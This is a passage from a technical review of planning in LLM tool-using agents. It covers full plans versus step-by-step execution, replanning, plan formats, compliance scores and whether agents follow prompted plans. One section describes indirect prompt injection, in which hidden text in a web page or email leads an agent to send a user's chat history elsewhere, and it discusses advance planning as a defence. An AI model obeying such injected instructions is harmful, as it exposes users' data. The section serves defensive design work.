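Otani and colleagues also ran the tasks without this help. On the knowledge-base questions, removing it changed the accuracy of both designs by similar amounts, within 2.5 points of each other, for every model except Gemini-3-Flash. Gemini's accuracy on GraphQ fell 17.8 points with step-by-step execution and 7.8 with full plans. For the HotpotQA tasks, they made search harder by having the tool return only the top result instead of the top ten. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell 6.7 points with full plans and rose 1.4 with step-by-step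 execution, while Gemini's fell 6.5 with full plans and 19.0 with step-by-step execution. Less helpful tools therefore did not give step-by-step execution a general advantage.

But even without the help, the agents had some information about the schema. Each prompt contained ten solved questions chosen for their similarity to the current one, and these probably included many of the names the model needed. On KQA Pro, a failed call still returned the closest name in the knowledge base, so one failure could be enough for a full-plan agent to correct its plan.

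Otani and colleagues used a model to remove HotpotQA questions in which one lookup could return several candidates that the agent would then have to check individually, such as all the players on a team. They did this to control the structure of the tasks, but it also removed cases where a plan would need a loop or a branch. Neither agent used the models' built-in tool-calling interfaces, which might have improved the step-by-step agent's results.

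The results therefore apply to well-defined questions about stable data, with tools that return an error when they fail. For such tasks, the results are good evidence that an agent can plan ahead and replan only when a call fails.

### Repeated calls

Part of Gemini-3-Flash's trouble with step-by-step execution was that it often repeated calls with the same arguments. On GraphQ, it repeated at least one call in 35.8% of tasks when it worked step by step and in none when it wrote full plans. On HotpotQA, the rates were 45.5% and 5.9%, and they rose to 66.9% and 13.9% when the search tool was given only the top result.

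In one task, the agent had to find out which film director, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and producer. The step-by-step agent tried three differently worded searches for Schlesinger's occupations, all of which failed, and then repeated the third word for word. After the first failure, its reasoning text began "I'm starting by investigating the first question", as if it had not searched yet. The full-plan agent's searches failed too, but it switched to Albert and then came back to Schlesinger with a more specific query.

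After a failure, both agents read the same kind of history, but one is prompted to write only the next call and the other to write a plan for all the remaining steps. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning all the way to the answer may lead the model to reconsider its strategy, while choosing one call makes it easy to retry the last one. They also point out that a full-plan agent has fewer opportunities to repeat itself, because it replans only after failures. They offer both explanations as conjectures.

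Repetition didn't always reduce accuracy. GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of the HotpotQA tasks when it worked step by step, compared with 6.3% when it used full plans, but its accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B repeated calls in less than 3% of tasks with either design in the main experiments. The problem seems to depend heavily on the model, so a developer who sees it could change the model or have the software reject identical calls before giving up on step-by-step execution.

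### Results from 2023 and 2024

Researchers had already reported accurate single-shot plans with models that are now obsolete. In 2023, Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct using GPT-3.5, whose context window held only 4,096 tokens. ReWOO scored higher on all six public benchmarks and used 64% fewer tokens on average. Xu and colleagues reported an average accuracy gain of 4.4 points, but the scores in their results table give an average of 2.6.

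Some of these benchmarks are poor tests of tool use. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the same model got 80.6% right with no tools, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct. ReWOO may have beaten ReAct there only because it interfered less with what the model already knew.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return "No evidence found." On HotpotQA, ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. Since the tools returned no information, ReWOO's remaining correct answers must have come from what its model learned in training. The test is better evidence of how each agent behaves when its tools break than of whether it can find the information another way.

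The analysis of 100 failures from each agent is more useful. Bad reasoning played a part in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often switched back and forth between tools until it ran out of context, and it reached the token limit in 18 cases. ReWOO never reached the limit, but its plans sometimes wrongly assumed what a tool would return. For example, it would plan to look up a person on Wikipedia and extract their age from a result that didn't contain it. The argument for interleaving predicts this kind of failure, and checking only for failed calls could miss it.

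*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 882 tasks that combined tools for text, images and audio, such as identifying a garment in a photograph and then looking it up. All ten chose tools more accurately when they wrote the whole plan at once than when they worked step by step. The gap was smaller for larger models such as GPT-4 than for weaker ones. Models working step by step tended to end the run after a message that a call had succeeded, even if the user's request needed another tool.

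The benchmark favours advance planning because every task has a fixed sequence of at most three tools. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that no task requires the plan to change in response to an earlier step's output. Their main scores also measure how closely the agent's choice of tools matches a reference plan, rather than whether it succeeds at the task.

### Exploratory tasks on the web

Websites are a harder test for advance planning, because an agent often can't know what a page contains before opening it. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, trained one model to write plans and another to carry them out by clicking and typing. They tested the pair on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on sites modeled on real ones, such as a shop and a discussion forum.

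| Planner | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| None | 36.97% |
| One plan at the start | 43.63% |
| New plan after every action | 53.94% |
| New plan after every action, with written reasoning | 57.58% |

Replanning added ten points, or 17 tasks. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of following the top contributor to a software project on GitHub. The initial plan can't include the contributor's name, so it can only include a general step to find and follow that person. Once the agent opens the list of contributors, the planner can put the name into the next plan. With a fixed plan, the agent did well at opening particular pages, sorting tables and posting comments. It had more trouble interpreting search results or a list of past orders, or when a search returned nothing.

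The agents with a planner use the plan-and-execute design. Even when the plan is fixed, the model that carries it out reads the current page before each action, so the experiment measures the value of updating a written plan and doesn't test single-shot planning. The replanning model was also trained on extra examples of replanning, which may account for part of the gain.

The quality of the plan mattered too. When Erdogan and colleagues gave their best-trained executor plans from an untrained planner, it completed only 23.63% of the tasks, well below its score with no plan. When an agent fails with a plan, the cause may therefore be a bad planner rather than how far ahead it planned.

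A later study found a smaller benefit from replanning. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) selected 158 tasks from the full WebArena benchmark. An agent without a planner had failed each of these tasks in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. They compared a fixed plan with one that the agent rewrote at every step, with five attempts at each task. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 5.1% of the tasks at least once with either kind of plan. Rewriting the plan raised that rate from 2.5% to 5.1% with Qwen-2.5-VL and from 5.7% to 9.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

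Rewriting the plan let two of the three models complete more tasks, but agents with fixed plans were more consistent on the tasks they could do. With Gemini, they succeeded in 53% of attempts at those tasks, compared with 39% for agents that rewrote their plans. Multiplying this rate by the share of tasks the agent could do gives its overall success rate, which was about 3.0% with fixed plans and 3.7% with rewritten ones. Gemini's success rate rose to about 5.5% when it wrote the fixed plan as a short narrative instead of a list, so the plan's format made more difference than whether the agent could rewrite it.

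Zambrano and colleagues found that agents that kept rewriting their plans often repeated actions, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as finished too soon. These numbers rest on only a few completed tasks, since 5.7% of 158 is nine. The two designs also differed in how the plan was produced, with a separate run of a model writing the fixed plan while the other agent planned and acted in the same response. The fixed-plan agent again read the page at every step, so neither web study tested a complete list of clicks written before the agent had seen the pages. Such a list would probably do badly on most of these sites.

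### How often to replan

An agent that reads every result doesn't have to write a new plan every time. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat replanning as a choice with costs and benefits. Let $c_t$ be what the agent has in its context at step $t$, and let $V(c_t, p)$ be the future reward it can expect if it follows plan $p$ from there. The benefit of replanning is the expected improvement over the old plan:

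$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c_t, p_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The cost has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

$C_{\text{plan}}$ combines the text the model writes, the time it takes, and a noise term for the harm from changing plans too often, such as abandoning a half-finished subgoal or retracing steps. The noise term grows as the agent replans more often and shrinks as its plans get better. An agent should replan when the benefit, $A_{\text{plan}}$, is greater than $C_{\text{plan}}$. The benefit tends to rise as a plan gets older and after a surprising observation, so surprise would be a reasonable trigger for replanning even when no call has failed.

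Paglieri and colleagues tested how planning frequency affects the performance of Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like network where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. They instructed the agent to plan before every action, at fixed intervals, or never, and ran each version 100 times. In both environments, an intermediate frequency did better than either extreme. They then trained a smaller model to decide when to plan in Crafter. It learned faster and reached difficult goals more consistently than a model trained the same way without plans.

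These agents read every observation however often they replan, so their results don't measure the value of hiding observations. They do show that an agent that reads every result can do worse when it replans after each one than when it replans less often. *Plan-and-Act* found that replanning after every action beat never replanning, but it tested no frequency in between. It calls its own approach inefficient and suggests letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

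### Inspecting a plan and protecting it from tool output

Another advantage of a complete plan is that it can be checked before anything happens. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends adding a verifier between the planner and the software that executes the plan. The verifier can be a person, a set of rules or another language model, preferably one with a different prompt so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. A person can also approve an interleaved agent's calls one at a time, but when asked to approve reading a confidential file, they wouldn't know that the agent's next call would email it to someone outside the company.

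Placeholders limit what the verifier can check. A plan might show that the agent will email a summary of a report to the chief executive, but the verifier can't check the summary because it doesn't exist yet. If the plan is a program with branches, the verifier has to check every path through it.

Checking a plan may also do little to improve the final result. *Prefix Executability* (2026) compared two agents that followed the same kind of written plan, only one of which had its plan checked beforehand. With GPT-5.4 on the Tool-Sandbox benchmark, the agent with the check did much better on the paper's measures of executability (0.94 against 0.48 on one of them). But the agent without the check had the highest final success rate, at 0.69.

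Advance planning also gives some protection against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that a tool will return. An interleaved agent that reads a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to some address may treat it as genuine and write the call. If the model writes every call before any tool runs, the hidden text cannot add a call.

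Malicious text in a tool's output can still affect the data that passes between calls. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't make the agent use a different tool, but can get malicious text into the email. They therefore recommend filtering what tools return and requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions. Their work is a design guide and includes no attack experiments, but the basic protection follows from the model writing the plan before any tool runs.

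The protection gets weaker as the plan gets more flexible. In a program with branches, the attacker's text might determine which branch runs, although it can't create a new one. An agent that replans after failures reads tool output when it writes the new plan, so an attacker who can cause a failure and control the error message may be able to influence every later call. If a ReAct-style agent carries out each step, injected text can redirect it within that step. Del Rosario and colleagues suggest limiting this damage by giving the agent only the tools it needs for the current step. While calculating a total, for example, it would have a calculator but no way to send email.

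## How planned and realised action sequences are represented

To check whether an agent followed its plan, a researcher has to record the plan and the actions in a form that allows comparison, and the choice of form can determine the answer. Suppose the plan for the question about Google and Instagram's parent company is a numbered list that starts with Google. An agent that looks up Instagram first has departed from that list, but it would have followed the plan exactly if the plan recorded only which calls need which results.

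### Forms of written plan

The simplest plan is an ordered list of tool calls with every argument filled in. Because the list is ordered, it can't show that two calls are independent. It also has no place for an argument whose value isn't yet available.

Placeholders like ReWOO's labels let a plan include arguments whose values aren't known yet. Ma and colleagues use a more precise notation that names an earlier step and one field of its output. A Wikipedia search can then receive just the word "kimono" from an image classifier instead of everything the classifier returned. But a placeholder only copies a value, so it can't add two results or skip a call when a result is empty.

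A list of steps in ordinary language can include conditions and repetition, as in "check each shelf until you find the vase", but software can't execute it or enforce its structure. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared models' plans for web tasks with subgoals that people had written. In ordinary-language plans, 60.6% of steps corresponded directly to one of these subgoals, compared with 67.7% in plans written in PDDL, a formal language from classical planning. Some plans left out implicit requirements, and others included low-level assumptions that might not hold.

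A dependency graph shows only the links between calls, without putting all the calls in a single order. Otani and colleagues draw the running example as a graph with one node for each of its four calls. An arrow runs from the Instagram lookup to the request for its parent company, and another from that request to the comparison. A third runs from the Google lookup to the comparison, and no arrow connects the Google lookup with either Instagram call.

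Otani and colleagues describe the shape of a graph with two numbers. The depth $d$ is the number of calls in the longest chain of dependent calls. Here that chain is the Instagram lookup, the parent-company request and the comparison, so $d = 3$. The breadth $b$ is the total number of calls, $|V|$, divided by the depth:

$$b = \frac{|V|}{d} = \frac{4}{3}$$

If every call takes the same time and software can run any number at once, the depth gives the running time and the breadth gives the speed-up over running the calls one by one. Comparing ten companies through ten direct lookups and one comparison would give a depth of 2 and a breadth of 5.5. Because breadth is an average, different graphs can have the same depth and breadth. The running example would keep both values if the Google lookup fed into the parent-company request instead of the comparison.

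Arrows also mean different things in different graphs. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for tool planning, distinguishes resource dependencies, where one tool's output has the right type to be another's input, from temporal dependencies, where one tool comes after another. Its graph of 40 everyday services, such as web search and shopping, has 1,560 temporal links, one in each direction between every pair of tools, so the graph itself doesn't rule out any order.

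A basic dependency graph cannot represent loops or branches, because it has no cycles and every node in it runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that frameworks such as LangGraph add nodes for control structures and use separate types of arrow for data flow and control flow. It also notes that no standard format yet preserves both the meaning of a model's plan and the properties that formal verification needs.

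Programs can express all of this, including calculations on results. But a program with a loop, like the one over four database tables, has no fixed depth or breadth until it has run. Models may also make more mistakes in code. Ma and colleagues found in 2024 that most models wrote executable plans more often in JSON than in Python, although they chose tools about equally well in both. The gap was smaller for models specialised in code, and it may have closed since.

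*PGPO* (2025) favours pseudocode because it is more structured than ordinary language and shorter than executable code. There is little evidence that any one format is best for agents that interpret the plan themselves. Zambrano and colleagues tested sequential lists, checklists, pseudocode and narratives on their hard web tasks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and carried out the plan, the 95% confidence intervals on one measure overlapped for all four formats, from 43–77 for pseudocode to 68–93 for narratives.

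The loosest form of plan is a list of broad phases. The system prompt of SWE-agent, a bug-fixing agent, gives such a plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. It names no tools or arguments, and each phase may take one call or many. Because it leaves nearly every decision to the agent, almost nothing the agent observes would require changing the plan.

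| Form | Parallel work | Branches and loops | Unknown arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered list of calls | No | No | No |
| List with placeholders | Implied by the placeholders | No | Copied from earlier results |
| Dependency graph | Yes | Only with added control nodes | Copied from earlier results |
| Program | Yes, with suitable code | Yes | Copied or calculated |
| Broad phases | Left to the agent | Left to the agent | Left to the agent |

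### Logs and phase strings

The raw log of a run contains every call and observation in order, usually with the reasoning text. It is the most complete record, but logs are long and hard to compare line by line. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-agent repairing the same bug in Django, a web framework, with two different models. Both runs succeeded and produced almost the same patch, but the run with Devstral-small took 15 steps and the one with DeepSeek-V3 took nine.

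Liu, Chen and colleagues reduce each log to a string of phases, with L for localising the bug, P for patching and V for validation. A subscript gives the number of consecutive actions in the same phase. The Devstral run becomes $L_5P_5LPV$ and the DeepSeek run becomes $L_6P$. The missing V in the second string makes it obvious that the DeepSeek agent submitted its patch without testing it, which a reader could easily miss in the log.

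They also turn each log into a graph in which every distinct action is a node and arrows show the order in time. When the agent repeats an action, an arrow leads back to that action's node and makes a loop. This helps spot an agent that is stuck, but it isn't a dependency graph, because an arrow from one call to the next doesn't mean that the second used the result of the first.

A phase string's accuracy depends on the rules for labelling actions. The same command can belong to different phases, so Liu, Chen and colleagues label actions by context. They count running a test as localisation if the agent hasn't patched anything yet and as validation if it has. They therefore never label a test V if the agent runs it before its first patch, whatever the test was for.

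### Recovering the dependency graph from a log

Logs don't record which calls depended on which, so researchers have to infer the realised dependency graph. Sun and Kazakov draw an arrow from one call to a later one if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier call's output also appear in the later call's arguments. The match is case-sensitive and ignores differences in the amount of white space.

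In the running example, the parent-company request returns "Meta", which is also an argument of the comparison. The name is just long enough for the method to draw the arrow between them. If the request had returned only "IBM", the method would have drawn no arrow because the name is too short.

A match can still be misleading, since the model may have learned "Meta" in training or copied "Google" from the user's question. The later call's arguments also include their labels, so two calls that both use a label such as "user_id" might match even if their values differ.

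Sun and Kazakov checked for accidental matches with a stricter rule, which counts a link only when an identifier from one call's output reappears as an identifier in a later call. The rule kept 312 of 414 links and added no new ones. The 102 dropped links are the most likely to be accidents, though the rule would also drop a genuine reuse of something like a street address. The paper's link counts are not quite consistent, as the main text gives 286 for the same set of pairs.

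Both rules miss links in which the agent transforms the value. For example, the agent might count the 12 orders returned by a lookup and pass the number 12 to another tool, or it might convert a date to a different format. In both cases, the second call depends on the first, but no long enough piece of text from the first call's output reappears in the second call.

The rules also miss pure control flow, where a result determines whether a call happens without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose a customer gives an order number and asks to cancel the order. The agent checks the order's status, sees that it hasn't shipped, and cancels it. The cancellation depended on the status check, but the only value the two calls share is the order number, which came from the customer. The same happens when a search returns nothing and the agent tries different words. Much of what an interleaved agent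 gains by reading observations comes from using them to decide which call to make next, so a recovered graph can make the agent look less responsive to its results than it was.

### Scoring a run against a list of phases

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, built on the phase strings to measure how closely a run matches a plan. Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of phases that appear anywhere in the run. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at least once:

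$$PPC = \frac{|\Phi \cap \mathcal{L}|}{|\Phi|}$$

Order compliance uses the position $i_k$ at which each planned phase first appears in the run. It is the length of the longest increasing subsequence (LIS) of these positions, taken in the order of the plan, divided by the number of planned phases $m$:

$$POC = \frac{\mathrm{LIS}(i_1, \ldots, i_m)}{m}$$

In one example, the agent started reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. The plan's order was navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, so the starting steps in that order are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. The measure counts only the first appearance of each phase.

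Phase fidelity falls when the agent does things that belong to no planned phase:

$$PPF = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup \mathcal{L}|}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

Suppose an agent is instructed to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, but only navigates and patches. It carries out two of the four phases, so phase compliance is 0.5. Those two are in the right order, but the formula divides by four, so order compliance is also 0.5. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so phase fidelity is 1. The overall score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

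The same formulas give these scores for other departures from the four-phase plan:

| What the agent does | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skips reproduction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Reproduces before navigating | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Adds one unplanned phase | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Only navigates and patches | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

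Liu, Dehghan and colleagues chose the geometric mean to give the three parts equal weight, but a skipped phase lowers two of them, so omissions lower the score more than other departures do. This also means order compliance can never exceed phase compliance. One row of their results has an average order compliance of 0.77 and an average phase compliance of 0.72, which is impossible under the formulas, so there may be a mistake in the table or the code.

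The scores depend on labels too. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automatic ones. But the sample contained only the first action in each planned phase, so it didn't test how well the software recognises unplanned actions.

The labelling rule also partly determines the order of the labelled steps, because it counts a newly written test as reproduction before the first patch and as validation after it. One of the plans in the study put the patch before the reproduction test. If the usual rule applied there, an agent that followed the plan exactly would appear to have skipped reproduction.

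### Scoring tools, links and arguments

Phase scores don't reflect which tools the agent used. Benchmarks for tool planning compare plans in more detail, but usually against a reference plan rather than a realised sequence. For TaskBench, Shen and colleagues sampled small graphs of tools and had GPT-4 write a user request to fit each one, so every request came with a reference graph.

They score a model's plan with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's items that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's items that the model included):

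$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Node F1 applies this to the tools and edge F1 to the links between them. An edge counts as correct only if both of its ends are right. Suppose a model's plan for the running example leaves out the parent-company request and compares Google directly with Instagram. If the two lookups are treated as separate nodes, the plan has three of the four reference nodes and no wrong ones, so its node F1 is 0.86. It has only one of the three reference edges and one wrong edge, so its edge F1 is 0.4.

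This pattern is common in Shen and colleagues' results. GPT-4 scored 81.5 out of 100 on nodes and 54.7 on edges for a set of AI tools from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the gap shows how much a score based only on tool names can miss. Ma and colleagues' tool score compares sets of names, so it would not drop if a plan looked up Google but left out Instagram, because both calls use the same tool.

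For plans that form a single chain, TaskBench also reports a normalised edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to correct the sequence, adjusted for scale. Two further F1 scores measure arguments, one for names alone and one for names and values together. On the everyday services, GPT-4 scored 97.0 for names and 71.1 for names and values together.

These formulas would work equally well for comparing a realised sequence with the agent's own written plan, with the realised sequence replacing the model's plan and the written plan replacing the reference. Low recall would then indicate that the agent omitted planned calls, and low precision that it added calls that were not in the plan. Any gaps in the method used to recover the graph would also affect the edge scores.

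### Departures from a plan

The running example can illustrate the main ways in which a run can differ from its plan:

| Departure | Example | Scores that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The agent writes "Meta" without requesting the parent company | Phase compliance, node recall |
| Added | It looks for a second source on Google's size | Node precision; phase fidelity if the call belongs to a new phase |
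| Reordered | It looks up Instagram before Google | Order compliance between phases, edit distance between calls |
| Changed arguments | It looks up "Facebook" instead of "Instagram" | F1 for argument values |
| Replanned | After a failed lookup, it writes a new plan based on web search | None of them directly |

Filling in a placeholder doesn't count as changing an argument, because the plan left the value open on purpose. Splitting one step into several calls doesn't necessarily count as an addition. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* categorises steps that break a human subgoal into smaller pieces separately from steps that match nothing.

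Runs in which the agent replans need separate treatment because they involve two plans. If a researcher compares the whole run with the original plan, every call made under the new plan may count as a departure, even if the agent followed each plan while it applied. A fair comparison checks each call against the latest plan in the context when the model wrote that call. This requires a log of when the plan changed.

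A low score can result from good judgement. If a bug report already identifies the faulty line, the agent loses little by skipping the reproduction test. Some agents in *From Plan to Action* also ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice but lowered their phase fidelity because the plan didn't mention it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues therefore recommend treating compliance as a "process-level signal rather than a maximized objective".

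When an agent goes back from patching to localisation, Liu, Chen and colleagues check the log to see whether its last edit succeeded, which can help to distinguish adaptation from trouble. If the edit failed, the agent is probably looking for the right place again, whereas if it succeeded, the agent may be looking for tests to run. This is a rule of thumb, as an edit can succeed technically and still be wrong.

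A high score doesn't show that the plan caused the actions. In the running example, only three orders of the four calls respect the dependencies, so an agent that had never seen the plan and picked one of those orders at random would exactly match a numbered plan a third of the time. Training can also produce a match. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that agents followed much of the standard plan for fixing bugs even when it was missing from their prompt.

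Testing whether a plan influences an agent's actions requires changing the plan while keeping the task the same. For example, a researcher could give half the runs a list that starts with Google and the other half a list that starts with Instagram. Either order works, so if the agents' first lookup changes with the list over many runs, the plan is influencing their actions.

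## Whether agents follow a written plan

In 2026, two groups of researchers changed the plans in agents' prompts and recorded how the agents' behavior changed. Their experiments are relevant to an older disagreement about what a plan is for.

### Programs and resources

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrasted two views of plans. On the first, a plan is a program. A planner works out the procedure, and a simple executive performs it step by step without any judgement. If something goes wrong, the executive stops and returns control to the planner. On the second view, which they favoured, using a plan is like following another person's directions. The agent treats the plan as "one resource among others" and keeps deciding for itself what to do next.

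Suchman (1985) drew a similar distinction in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She wrote that cognitive scientists took plans to come before actions and to prescribe them at any level of detail, while some social scientists treated plans as a product of action in particular situations.

ReWOO and LLMCompiler treat plans as programs, since ordinary software executes them. Agents that replan only after a failed call also fit this view. Agre and Chapman compared replanning only after a failure to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". Someone going to the kitchen for a pen should change plans if the kitchen door is closed, but also if there is a pen on a desk outside. An agent that replans only after a failure could respond to the closed door but would miss the nearer pen, because the pen doesn't cause any step to fail.

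An interleaved agent, by contrast, can ignore a plan in its prompt. Whether its model nevertheless behaves like a simple executive is a question for experiments, and the two views give different answers:

| Change to the plan | Agent executes it as a program | Agent uses it as a resource |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Stops, or needs a new plan | Carries on, perhaps less well |
| Reordered | Acts in the new order | May keep an order that works better |
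| Wrong or incomplete | Repeats the mistake until a step fails | May correct it, but may also be misled |

The resource view rules out much less than the program view, because it is compatible with almost any mixture of following and ignoring a plan. An experiment can therefore count against the program view more easily than it can confirm the resource view.

Agre and Chapman also argued that orderly behaviour doesn't require a plan. Their program Pengi played a video game in which a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees. Its central system was entirely combinational logic, meaning circuits whose output depends only on their current input. Pengi worked out each action afresh from its current situation, yet its play showed complex patterns.

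### Eight plans for fixing bugs

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. Most runs were on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub. When its prompt included the standard plan of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, the agent fixed 64.8% of the bugs with Devstral-small, 56.3% with GPT-5 mini, 39.4% with DeepSeek-R1 and 38.4% with DeepSeek-V3.

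Of the seven other settings, one had no plan, two left out a phase, two added a phase, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps. The table gives the overall compliance score for successful runs, then for failed ones. The setting without a plan has no score because there was nothing to comply with.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
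|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Closing summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
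| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Standard with reminders | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Successful and failed runs followed the standard plan about equally well. The gap was wider on the hardest bugs, where DeepSeek-V3's compliance score was 0.88 in successful runs and 0.64 in failed ones. This doesn't show that compliance caused the successes, because an agent that never finds the bug may also never reach validation.

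### Workflows learned in training

Without a plan, the agent received the bug report and an instruction to change the code to meet the report's requirements. It still worked in recognisable phases. Most Devstral-small runs went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in the standard order, with some other actions in between. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often skipping reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly found the code, patched it and stopped.

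Liu and colleagues conclude that each model falls back on a workflow it learned in training. The task itself explains some of the order, since an agent can't patch code it hasn't found. But all four models had the same software, prompt and bugs, so the differences must come from the models. A model trained on records of successful bug fixes, for example, could have learned the sequence of phases along with the fixes. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by varying the training data.

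All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose own workflows resemble the standard plan, and large for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had often skipped parts of the plan when given it, so it seems a plan can help an agent that follows only some of it. Without the plan, its runs were also shorter and simpler, and Liu and colleagues think it settled on a patch too early.

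The plan sometimes hindered the models. Without the plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it, but only 4 to 16 remained after Liu and colleagues excluded bugs whose outcome varied between identical runs. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept patching the code but never passed the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of these fixes in training.

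### Incomplete plans

Liu and colleagues report that agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. They did not test plans that pointed to the wrong file or called for a harmful action.

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed noticeably fewer bugs when only the reproduction phase was removed from the plan. They also wrote reproduction tests less consistently than they did with no plan. Leaving a step out of a plan seems to discourage the step, whereas deleting the whole plan lets the model's usual workflow take over. The two models still reproduced the bug in some runs, whereas a system that executed the plan like a program would skip the missing phase every time.

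With the reproduction phase removed from the plan, GPT-5 mini's compliance rose from about 0.76 to 0.88, even though its success fell. The model often skipped that phase under the standard plan, so removing it brought the plan closer to what the model already did. A higher compliance score therefore doesn't always mean that the plan has more influence on the agent.

GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation phase, which it used to catch and correct faulty patches. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation anyway, did only slightly worse.

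DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. When the plan omitted the reproduction phase, the model wrote tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format in 349 runs, and the software ended those runs after repeated errors. Adding a closing summary, a step unrelated to fixing the bug, led to the same problem in 413 runs. These failures show that the model was sensitive to the prompt, but not that it depended on any particular phase of the plan.

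### A different order and regular reminders

The reordered plan put patching before reproduction. An agent that ignores this change and follows the standard order has an order compliance of 3/4. Listed in the new plan's order, its four phases first appear at positions 1, 3, 2 and 4, and the longest increasing subsequence of those positions has three members.

Devstral-small's average order compliance in successful runs was exactly 0.75, and it carried out 99% of the planned phases. It would get about these scores if it ignored the new order almost every time, and the logs show that it usually did reproduce the bug before patching. It also fixed moderately fewer bugs than with the standard plan, so either the new text affected its work within the phases or the drop was partly chance.

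DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to patching, as the reordered plan required, but it had done the same with no plan. It fixed 196 bugs with the reordered plan and 191 with the standard one. On the bugs with stable outcomes, its success rate fell from 38.3% to 38.0%, so there is little evidence that reordering the plan affected its success.

Liu and colleagues report that repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. They suggest that the standard plan, which appears at the start of the context, loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate after it. But compliance with the plan rose only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 and hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. The reminders may have helped by returning the agent's attention to the bug, as Liu and colleagues also suggest, rather than by making it follow the plan's phases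 more closely. Testing reminders that restate only the goal would help separate these explanations.

The paper also says that compliance stayed similar for every model except DeepSeek-V3, but in its own figures DeepSeek-R1's score in failed runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42.

Chance affects all these comparisons. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and found that DeepSeek-R1 had the same outcome all three times on only 287 of the 500 bugs, and Devstral-small on 308. They repeated the other comparisons on the bugs with consistent outcomes and got similar results. This reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it, because an agent that fixes a bug three times can still fail on the fourth attempt.

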